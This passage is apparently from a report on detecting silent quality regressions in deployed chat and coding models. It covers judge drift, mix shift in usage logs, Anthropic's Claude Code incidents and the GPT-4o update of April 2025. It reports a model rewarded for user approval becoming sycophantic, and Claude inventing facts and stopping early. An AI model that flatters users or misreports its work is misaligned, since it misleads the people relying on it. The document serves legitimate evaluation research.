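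Length also biases ratings, because people and model judges often assume longer answers are more thorough. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports that most of the apparent improvement from training chat models on human preferences came from longer answers. An update that only adds text can therefore look like an improvement, and one that only removes text, such as the October 2026 update that shortened GPT-6 Luna's health answers by 12%, can look worse than it is. Adjusting scores for length reduces this bias. The harness can also affect length, as Anthropic's word limit in Claude Code did, so testers should record the system prompt with each measurement.

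### When the judge changes

Most sycophancy scores depend on a judge, which is often a hosted model that can itself change without notice. OpenAI also used model graders to compare the safety of the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time.

A judge makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of sycophantic answers that it flags, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of other answers that it correctly passes. If the true rate of sycophancy is θ, the judge will on average report

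$$r=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Suppose 82 of 1,000 answers are sycophantic, a true rate of 8.2%. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags about 74 of them, plus about 46 of the other 918, so the measured rate is 12%. If an update to the judge lowers its specificity to 92%, it flags about 73 of the 918, and the measured rate rises by almost a quarter, to 14.7%, even though the tested model has not changed.

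Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving the equation for the true rate:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{r+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

For the original judge, this gives (0.12 − 0.05)/0.85, or about 8.2%. For the updated judge, it gives (0.147 − 0.08)/0.82, also about 8.2%. But a tester who doesn't know about the update and keeps using the old specificity will get 11.4%, and the judge's drift will look like a change in the model.

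Testers estimate the two error rates by having people label a sample of answers, which adds uncertainty to the corrected rate. With 200 labeled sycophantic answers and 200 labeled non-sycophantic ones, the corrected rate has a 95% margin of error of about 3.3 points, even if the test set is very large. Nearly all of that comes from estimating specificity, because most answers aren't sycophantic. Testers should therefore use most of their labeling budget on non-sycophantic answers.

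No formula can correct for a judge that no longer distinguishes between answers. If q₀ + q₁ = 1, the judge flags good and bad answers equally often, and the denominator is zero. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found a similar problem when they had successive versions of open models score the same machine learning proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific comment on each. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, which contradicts the common assumption that newer judges are stricter.

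### Re-scoring old answers

Testers can separate drift in the judge from drift in the model by keeping the raw answers as well as the scores. If last month's answers scored 12% and this month's scored 14.7%, the tester can use today's judge to rescore last month's answers. If they now score 14.7% too, the judge has changed, but if they still score 12%, the model has probably changed, provided the difference exceeds the usual noise.

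Using one judge for both sets also removes much of its error from the comparison:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta_{\text{old}}=\frac{r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}}}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

The judge's false alarms raise both reported rates by nearly the same amount, so they mostly cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other. Dividing by the denominator corrects for the rest.

For continuous monitoring, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) keeps a fixed set of human-labeled answers and has the current judge re-score one of them at every fifth step. The monitored product can't affect these scores, so a shift relative to the human labels must come from the judge. Li tested this by switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 labeled answers, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another, typically after about 500 steps. With 50 labeled answers,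 re-scored a quarter as often, it detected only 7% of switches. The two judges agreed least about verbosity, which is another reason to count length directly.

The safest way to keep the judge's version fixed is to run an open-weight model locally, since a provider may withdraw even a dated snapshot. A newer judge isn't necessarily better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found no robust gain between adjacent releases of MiniMax's models.

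Even a frozen judge can become less accurate as the answers change. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that judges trained on older models' answers had trouble evaluating those of newer, stronger models. For example, if an update made flattery subtler and the judge's sensitivity fell from 90% to 70% on the new answers, the reported rate would drop from 12% to 10.3% even if the true rate stayed at 8.2%. Re-scoring the old answers would not reveal this, because the judge still handles those as well as before. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises testers not to assume the same error rates for two models without justification. To check whether the rates still hold, people have to label a sample of the new version's answers too, preferably mixed with old ones because raters' standards can also drift.

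## Can usage logs reveal that a model has changed?

Most of the methods above use prompts that a tester chose. Providers, and companies that build on their models, also keep logs of live use, which cover tasks that no tester thought of. These logs can show that something has changed, but on their own they rarely show whether the model or the requests changed.

### What live use leaves behind

Users seldom rate answers, so analysts mostly infer quality from what users do next.

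| Signal | What a rise may indicate | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | Worse answers | A more visible button, or bad press that prompts more people to rate |
| Regenerated answers | Unsatisfactory first attempts | Users who want several options, such as names for a product |
| Abandoned sessions | Users giving up | Users getting what they needed sooner |
| Longer or more numerous user messages | More correcting and explaining | Harder tasks or pasted documents |
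| Longer answers | A wordier model | Questions that need longer answers |
| More tool calls per task | A change in how the model works | Larger projects |
| Edits undone | Faulty code | Users changing their minds |

Users also give feedback within conversations, for example by rephrasing a request or pointing out a mistake. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled such feedback by hand in just over 100 conversations. Some came from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people shared in exchange for free access to GPT models. In the WildChat sample, 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth turn onward contained feedback. Feedback in later turns was often negative and rarely included praise. A shift toward longer conversations could therefore raise the rate of negative feedback even if the model had not changed.

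Praise is also an unreliable sign of quality. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model for complying with a jailbreak, so a safety fix could reduce praise. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before negative feedback as before praise, so a change in refusals might barely affect the feedback. Analysts should therefore count refusals directly.

Large logs require automatic labeling, but in this study GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

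### When the requests change and the model doesn't

Suppose a model refuses 20% of medical questions and 2% of all other requests. If 10% of requests are medical, the overall refusal rate is 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 2% = 3.8%. If the medical share rises to 20%, perhaps because of a flu outbreak, the overall rate becomes 5.6%, even though the model still refuses each kind of request at the same rate. This is called mix shift. A significance test on the overall rate can't distinguish mix shift from a change in the model, because the overall rate changes in both cases. With 10,000 requests before the outbreak and 10,000 during it, the rise in this example is about six standard errors.

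A change in the mix of requests can also hide a rise in refusals. Suppose the share of medical questions falls from 20% back to 10% while an update raises the refusal rate from 20% to 25% on medical questions and from 2% to 2.5% on the rest. The model now refuses a larger share of both kinds of request, but the overall refusal rate falls from 5.6% to about 4.8%.

*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which analyzed WildChat, found that the share of each topic changed substantially over time. Tutoring conversations averaged 3.13 turns, and greetings averaged 1.05. If tutoring's share of all conversations rose by ten percentage points and the share of greetings fell by the same amount, the average conversation would grow by 0.21 turns.

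### Reweighting, holdback groups and replay

The simplest remedy is to stratify, which means comparing the rates separately for each type of request. To get a single number, analysts can reweight the new rates by the old shares:

$$r_{\text{adj}}=\sum_k w_k^{\text{old}}\,r_k^{\text{new}}$$

Here *w* is the share of requests of type *k* and *r* is the refusal rate for that type. During the flu outbreak this gives 0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 2%, or 3.8% again.

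Reweighting depends on sorting requests correctly. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations from five chatbot platforms, used an open model to sort messages into 24 topics, and the model was right on 82% of a sample of 100. Suppose a simpler classifier put 82% of medical questions and 82% of other requests in the right group. During the outbreak, the refusal rate among requests labeled medical would rise from 8.0% to 11.6%, because more of them would actually be medical. The reweighted overall rate would rise from 3.8% to 5.0%, so reweighting would remove less than a third of the false increase. With 24 topics, fewer errors would fall into any one group, but some of the bias would remain.

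Even perfect category labels can't correct for a shift towards harder questions within a category. Users may also change what they ask because of the update. If a model starts refusing medical questions, some people will stop asking them, and those who continue may ask different kinds.

A provider can avoid the need for labels by keeping a small, randomly chosen group of users, called a holdback group, on the old version after moving everyone else to the new one. An event that changes what users ask about, such as a flu outbreak, affects both groups alike, so a lasting difference between them points to the update. If 5% of users are held back, detecting a rise in refusals from 3.8% to 4.8% with 80% power takes about 3,100 independent requests from the holdback group and 58,000 from everyone else. Requests from the same user aren't independent, so the real number would be higher.

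Only someone who can still run the old version can make this comparison. A company using the API can do so while the provider keeps the old snapshot available, but not after a silent update. In April 2026, Anthropic promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change to Claude Code that might make it less intelligent. A gradual rollout allows the same comparison until the last users receive the update, provided Anthropic chooses the early recipients at random.

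Replay means sending stored requests to both versions, or sending them to the new version and comparing its answers with the stored ones. This gives the paired design described earlier, with real requests as the prompts. It works best for single questions, because in a long conversation each user message after the first responds to what the old version wrote and may make no sense after a different answer. Replaying a coding session also requires restoring the files as they were, and replaying an email assistant's requests could send the emails again. Replay doesn't show how users would have reacted to the new answers, so someone has to score them.

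### Stella Laurenzo's analysis of Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, used their own logs to argue that it had gotten worse. According to VibeCodeHQ, the complaint appeared on the product's GitHub page on April 2. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links the account that posted it to Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD. Her collaborator Ben Vanik published the full report, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the report from 6,852 session files containing 17,871 thinking blocks (passages of reasoning) and 234,760 tool calls. Vanik calls the data his own, so the sessions may mainly reflect one person's work.

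The main finding is that Claude read far fewer files before changing code.

| Period in 2026 | File reads per edit | Edits to files Claude had not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 – February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| February 13 – March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| March 8 – 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

The typical thinking block also shrank, from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late that month.

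These changes are large, but the work changed too. According to the report, the user went from running 1–3 simultaneous sessions to 5–10 or more in early March, spread over ten projects. Its figures imply about 1,160 edits in the first period and almost 15,000 in the third. This could be mix shift, since the new projects may need less reading per edit. Mix shift explains February less well, because reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, before the expansion.

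The baseline is questionable too. In the report's weekly figures, the ratio fell from 21.8 to 6.3 between the last week of January and the first week of February, both within the period the report classifies as good. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so the earliest sessions probably ran on an older model. The logs also have gaps. Vanik says Claude deleted most of his January records, and the report counts 5,608 user prompts in February but only 1,498 API requests, although a prompt normally needs at least one request. The report's claim that requests rose 80-fold in March is therefore unreliable.

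Vanik wrote a script to catch phrases that suggest Claude is stopping too early or avoiding responsibility. It fired 173 times from March 8 onward and never before. This evidence of a change is weaker than it looks, because he added each phrase in response to a specific incident, and the report doesn't mention searching the older logs for the same phrases.

The report also argues that Anthropic had begun to ration thinking when its servers were busy. In March, the longest hourly median thinking length was 8.8 times the shortest, up from 2.6 times before. Without two early-morning hours that had 13 and 50 thinking blocks, the March ratio is still about 2.6. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied its changes were related to limits on computing power.

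### What Anthropic said at the time and later

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had stopped displaying the full reasoning but had not reduced it. Cherny also acknowledged that Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort in early March, and said Anthropic had notified users with a pop-up.

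The display change undermines part of the report, which closely ties the decline to the disappearance of visible thinking between March 5 and 12. Anthropic had lowered the default effort on March 4, so the timing doesn't distinguish the effects of the two changes. But the display change doesn't explain the shorter thinking blocks in late February, when all of them were still visible. It also doesn't explain the fall in file reading, because the report counted tool calls, which don't depend on what Claude Code displays.

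In an account published in April, Anthropic confirmed that Claude Code had become worse for some users and attributed this to three changes, which began on March 4, March 26 and April 16. The first change, a lower default effort, fits the further drop in reads per edit, from 3.2 in the last week of February to 1.7 in the week of March 16. The logs end on April 1, so the second change could have affected only their last week, and the third could not have affected them.

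None of the three can explain the February decline, which accounts for most of the fall in file reading. A possible cause is adaptive thinking, a feature introduced with Opus 4.6 that lets the model decide how much to reason. Cherny, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, discussed five sessions another user had submitted. All of them ran at high effort, yet the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts. He said that adaptive thinking seemed to allot too little reasoning to some turns and that his team was investigating. Anthropic's April account doesn't mention adaptive thinking. InfoQ (2026) also notes that the account doesn't verify every claim in Laurenzo's report, though the symptoms match closely.

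Rerunning a few of the February tasks in March, with the same code and settings, would have shown whether Claude read less on identical work.

The provider, Anthropic, also had trouble identifying the changes from its own signals. It began investigating in early March but at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

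### Research on live traffic

Few published studies seem to have applied change-point or distribution-shift methods to real language-model traffic. The clearest example is the AI scribe study by Zhou and colleagues, described earlier, which used clinical notes from before and after a real update.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that operators should score each completed interaction and raise an alarm when the scores depart from their usual pattern, using a method such as CUSUM. The paper has no traffic data. Xie notes that users adapt to earlier answers, so successive interactions aren't independent. Standard false-alarm calculations often assume independence.

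Other papers test their detectors on artificial data. *Recursive Governance* (2026) reports that its method flagged all seven AI agents with injected drift, but this was a simulation with a large shift. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) presents a detector for agents in production and sets its thresholds on 100 synthetic prompts. *You've Changed* (2025) can detect a changed model behind an API by comparing features such as word counts in text sampled at different times. It uses a fixed set of prompts, and on live traffic the same test would also react to mix shift.

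Older machine-learning systems often use the Population Stability Index to monitor their inputs:

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_k (w_k^{\text{new}}-w_k^{\text{old}})\,\ln\frac{w_k^{\text{new}}}{w_k^{\text{old}}}$$

When the medical share doubles from 10% to 20%, the index is 0.081. By a common rule of thumb, inputs are stable when the index is below 0.1, yet this shift raised the refusal rate by almost half. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes such monitoring as a poor fit for AI agents, partly because there is often no known right answer to check their work against.

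### Privacy

Limited access to usage data may explain much of this research gap. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) points out that the only descriptions of ChatGPT use across all its users come from the platforms. Outside researchers rely on donated conversations, and donors may use chatbots differently from other people.

Providers have usage logs, but privacy rules can limit who reads them. After Cherny described the five sessions, one user asked whether Anthropic employees could open a conversation with only its ID, which some companies forbid. Another recalled that submitting feedback creates an exception to Anthropic's promise not to use enterprise customers' data. If staff can read only submitted conversations, they mostly see failures. Cherny's five sessions suggest a cause, but they don't show how often the model skips its reasoning and still answers correctly.

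Automated analysis can cover far more conversations. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used what the company calls a privacy-preserving method to study about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Some measures, such as reads per edit, don't require anyone to read the text. Anthropic could check whether the decline in Vanik's logs was widespread by calculating that ratio across many users for February and March. Replay is harder to reconcile with privacy because it requires keeping the full requests and sending them through a model again.

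## Why do offline evaluations miss regressions?

An offline evaluation runs before a release or away from live traffic. Its prompts are fixed, so mix shift can't distort the result. But the evaluation will miss a regression if none of its prompts triggers the fault, or if the fault changes the score by less than the noise. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two episodes in which users noticed problems that its evaluations had not revealed.

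### Three infrastructure bugs in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September of that year.

| Fault | Dates | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | August 5 to September 16 (September 18 on Amazon's service) | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Stray Thai or Chinese characters and syntax errors appeared in answers | August 25 to 28 (Opus 4 and 4.1) or September 2 (Sonnet 4) | A small subset of users |
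| Sampling software sometimes dropped the most likely token | August 25 or 26 to September 4 (Haiku 3.5) or September 12 (Opus 3) | Haiku 3.5, possibly some Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 requests |

The routing bug affected few requests until August 29, when Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers. The change sent many more short requests to the wrong servers, and the worst hour was on August 31. Routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. Some users therefore got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

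About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. A low misrouting rate can affect that many users. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted independently, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

The sampling bug had a longer history. Before drawing a token, Anthropic's software discards the least likely candidates. On Google's TPU chips, it used a fast approximate method to find the most likely ones. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they thought was the cause, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a separate bug in the approximate method. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 and the first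 is dropped, the model picks the second 60% of the time and the third 40% of the time.

That bug occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and turning on debugging tools could change its behavior. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next, so an evaluation could include prompts capable of triggering the bug and still pass.

Anthropic's usual checks were benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and a trial release to a small "canary" group. The company says the evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A benchmark that scores only the final result counts a task as solved even if the model made a syntax error and spent several steps repairing it, although a user would see the error and have to wait for the repair.

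Such a fault is even harder to detect when it affects only a small share of requests. Suppose misrouting lowers the success rate on a request from 80% to 60%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate falls by only 0.16 percentage points, and a tester who draws separate random prompts for each period would need nearly a million per period to detect the drop reliably. If 16% are misrouted, the rate falls by 3.2 points and about 2,600 prompts per period are enough. Both figures assume test requests pass through the same router as everyone else's. If the tester sends them straight to a correctly configured server, the score won't fall at all. Anthropic promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch such faults.

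### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In the second episode, only the harness changed. On April 23, 2026, Anthropic reported that it had traced complaints about Claude Code to three changes, all of which also affected two related products.

| Change | Introduced | Undone or fixed | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
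| Caching bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic's evaluations partly caught the effect of lowering Claude Code's default effort to medium. They showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because, at high effort, the model occasionally ran for so long that the app seemed frozen. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, but most users kept the medium default even after Anthropic added notices about the setting. Anthropic later called the change the wrong tradeoff.

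The caching bug was a failure of testing. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each turn. Caching makes this cheaper, but the server clears the cache after a period of inactivity. To save users money, Anthropic intended to remove old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software removed all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' quotas faster.

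The faulty code passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and trial use by staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

Anthropic added the word limits because Opus 4.7 wrote more than its predecessor. They allowed 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested internally for several weeks and found no regression. While investigating the complaints, it removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation) and used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

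This result is hard to weigh because Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how many tasks the decisive one contained. With enough evaluations, a few scores will fall by chance. The drop in both models makes chance a less likely explanation, but seeing it again on new tasks would be stronger evidence. A small evaluation could also easily have missed a real loss. If the limits changed the result on 10% of tasks, with a net loss of three percentage points, a paired test on 200 tasks would detect the loss only about 27% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 870 tasks.

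### Why the faults looked like a general decline

In spring 2026, a user who kept the default settings and worked in short sessions would have had weaker answers from March 4, but not the forgetfulness. A second user, who chose high effort but often left sessions open over lunch, would have noticed nothing until March 26. A third, who chose high effort and never paused, would have been unaffected until April 16. Their complaints would have had no starting date or symptom in common.

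The 2025 bugs were just as hard to separate, because they caused different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's load balancing change, which had seemed harmless.

None of the three changes in the 2026 account was active between April 10 and April 16, except for any users who had not yet installed the fix. The account therefore also cannot explain any regressions that other users saw in that period.

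### Gaps between the test and the product

A benchmark that opens a new session for each task can't trigger a bug that appears only after an hour of idle time, no matter how many tasks it contains. Engineers can easily test for this by moving the software's clock forward, but only if they think to do it. Short tasks can also miss bugs that build up over a long conversation. The caching bug did more damage with each further turn, so a task that ended one turn after the pause would have shown little of it.

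Benchmarks sent directly to the API test the model with the benchmark's own system prompt and settings, so they would have missed all three changes to Claude Code. Testing the finished product solves this but multiplies the configurations to test. Three hardware platforms, five models, four effort levels and two kinds of session, new and resumed, make 120 combinations. At 870 tasks each, one full round would take more than 100,000 runs. Developers therefore test only some combinations and can miss faults in the others.

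Company staff may also use a different version of the product than the public does. InfoQ lists this as one reason Anthropic missed the faults. It can't be the whole explanation, because the display change hid the caching bug even when staff tested the public version.

In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer Fitch describes finding a bug in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The bug appeared only in release builds, the versions that customers install, so a developer who tested only an internal build would never have encountered it. A security measure in the October 1, 2025 release changed the environment variables, or background settings, passed to the programs that Codex started. Fitch says the bug affected only some setups and produced no obvious error message, so people just felt that Codex was slow. OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex that month and found no single large cause.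 The bug remained after that investigation, and Fitch reported it on January 8, 2026.

### Averages and easy questions

Even if the test prompts include the affected cases, the average score may hide the regression. Suppose a benchmark has 900 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. Lower reasoning effort leaves the success rate on easy tasks at 99% but cuts it on hard tasks from 60% to 45%. The overall score falls only from 95.1% to 93.6%, but a programmer who uses the model only for hard tasks sees a 15-point drop. A benchmark of only the easy tasks would show no loss. Anthropic hasn't published the scores behind its decision to lower the default, so whether this happened in March is unknown.

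Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict which correct answers an update would break. They studied five updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For example, when asked about the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 answered the blue whale, which the benchmark counts as correct, but Qwen3 answered the howler monkey. On multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, the new model's low confidence in its answer best predicted these failures. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the old and new models gave to the same text often added useful information. No signal worked best for every update, and combining several rarely helped.

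The programming results are uncertain because each update broke only 10 to 40 answers per benchmark. The method also requires access to the models' internals, which most commercial APIs don't provide, so a company can't yet use it to pick out the few prompts that a new version of GPT or Claude will fail.

### Prompt regression testing

Software developers rerun regression tests after every change to check that existing features still work. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, examined how companies that build on an API could do the same with prompts. They had five GPT-3.5 models label online comments and GitHub discussions as toxic or non-toxic, using four different prompts, and treated every pair of an older and a newer model as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 47 of 80 cases, and in 33 of those it fell by more than five points.

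The same update could raise accuracy with one prompt and lower it with another. Between the March and June 2023 snapshots of gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy on the comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a simple instruction but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when the prompt included two examples. The simple instruction was therefore the more accurate prompt in March but not in June. A developer using the alias would have received this update without choosing it.

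Accuracy is a poor measure of quality in this study, however. Only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, so a program that always answered "non-toxic" would have scored 95.9%, more than any model achieved with any prompt. The update from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised accuracy on the comments by about 12 points but lowered it by about 17 on the GitHub discussions, 42.5% of which were toxic. A greater tendency to answer "non-toxic" could explain both results and would fit the finding that 90% of the newly wrong answers on GitHub were about toxic discussions.

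Ma and colleagues concluded that developers should test slices of their data, such as toxic comments about politics. The overall average could hide a serious loss, while treating each prediction as a separate test would produce constant alarms, because about 11% of individual predictions went from right to wrong.

Testing each slice separately takes more data than testing the overall average. Suppose an update breaks 25% of the answers in a slice and corrects 5%, a net loss of 20 points. A paired test needs about 60 prompts to detect this loss with 80% power. Testing 20 slices while limiting the total risk of a false alarm to 5% takes about 110 prompts per slice, or about 2,200 in all. Detecting smaller losses takes many more prompts.

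Offline evaluations also miss regressions in requirements that companies don't test. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *What Prompts Don't Say* that models met requirements missing from the prompt 41.1% of the time. But prompts that left requirements out were twice as likely to get worse when the model or the wording changed, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. For example, a model might always have given prices in euros without being told to. If nobody wrote that requirement down, there is probably no test for it either. Stating every requirement in the prompt isn't a reliable solution, because requirements can conflict and models can follow only so many instructions.

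*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that companies write a "production contract" with measurable limits for each kind of risk. For example, a coding assistant might have to pass 95% of its database tests and always return valid JSON. If a new model breaks one of these limits, a "compatibility gate" blocks it until someone reviews the problem.

They tried the idea on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Login and database code stayed stable, while JSON tasks changed more between models. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. But repeated runs of the same prompt also varied in this trial, so the failure could have been chance. Three to five runs are also too few to establish that a model meets a limit of 100%. A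 model that breaks the format 20% of the time will still pass all five runs about a third of the time.

A company can test a new snapshot before adopting it and reject it if it fails. It can't do this with a silent update because the provider has already replaced the old version, so tests can only detect a regression afterwards. The tests also have to run on a schedule, since the company doesn't know when a silent update happens. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a small, frozen suite of core tasks and past failures, both periodically and after known changes, and comparing the results with earlier ones.

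For planned updates, *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio rewrites its prompts until they pass a set of migration tests on the new model, then runs separate regression tests. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure shortened the process to a couple of weeks. The separate tests matter because repeated rewriting can overfit a prompt to the migration tests.

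### Have the remedies worked?

The production evaluations that Anthropic promised in 2025 may have helped it in 2026. The company says it could immediately confirm that its API and inference layer (the software that runs the models) were unaffected, but not whether it used those evaluations to do so. They would have been little help with the faults in Claude Code, which arose in a different layer.

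In April 2026, Anthropic promised to run a broad suite of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep using ablation to measure each line's effect. This could have caught the word limits, but with 50 lines and 870 tasks, removing each line in turn takes 43,500 runs, plus 870 with the full prompt. At the 5% significance level, two or three harmless lines would appear to matter by chance. Ablation can also miss two lines that have the same effect, because removing either one leaves the other in place. Testing every pair would require another 1,225 versions of the prompt.

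Soak periods, in which a change runs on a limited scale before wider release, and the promised gradual rollouts will catch a fault only if some measure responds to it. The word limits had passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic was already releasing changes to canary groups first in 2025. A soak period would be more likely to catch the caching bug, since ordinary users naturally leave sessions idle, but someone would still have to connect their complaints with the change.

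The next large prompt change came in July. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. Anthropic had also found no regression before it released the word limits, so this result is reassuring only if the new evaluations are more sensitive than the earlier ones. The article doesn't give their size or a margin of error, and it doesn't mention a soak period.

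Anthropic promised that more employees would use the public version of Claude Code. In notes from July 2026, Willison writes that new features still go to employees first. The two practices are compatible if enough employees stay on the public version, but Anthropic hasn't said what share do.

Anthropic also promised better code review. When it tested its reviewer on the code that had caused the caching bug, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. Opus 4.7 needed access to other relevant code, which the company is now adding to its reviews. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that, in a wider retrospective test, automated review would have stopped roughly one in three of the bugs behind earlier problems on claude.ai before release. That would be useful, but it leaves two-thirds undetected, and the report doesn't give the number of false alarms.

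Faults have continued to reach users. In November 2026, Anthropic's Edwin Arbus said the company had quickly fixed a bug from the first two days of its Fable 5 model, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*. The quick fix might mean that monitoring has improved, or only that this bug was easier to see. Determining which would require a record of the faults Anthropic's checks stopped before release and those users found first.

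## Why do A/B tests approve updates that users then reject?

An A/B test gives the current version of a product to one randomly chosen group of users and a new version to another, then compares how the groups respond. It tests the finished product on real tasks, which many offline evaluations don't. But the result depends on what the company measures, and if it measures immediate approval, an update can win because of behavior that users later complain about. The best-documented example is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model more sycophantic.

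### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. To make an update, OpenAI tests many small changes to the training process separately, then combines them into one model. Training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

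The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It hasn't published the weights of the signals, but a simple case shows how the balance can tip. If the thumbs signal has weight *w*, the total reward is

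$$R=(1-w)\,r_{\text{primary}}+w\,r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings have a weight of *w* = 0.2, the honest answer has the higher combined score, 0.76 against 0.66, but at *w* = 0.5 it falls behind, 0.70 against 0.75. The flattering answer scores higher whenever *w* is above 0.4.

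OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new model generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Users in a small A/B test also seemed to like the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI had narrowed many candidates to a handful and that a version called HH won the A/B test. According to four employees, users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

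The objections came from staff who try out each model by hand before release. In OpenAI's account, some of them felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI released the model anyway because the test results were good.

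The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It edited the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

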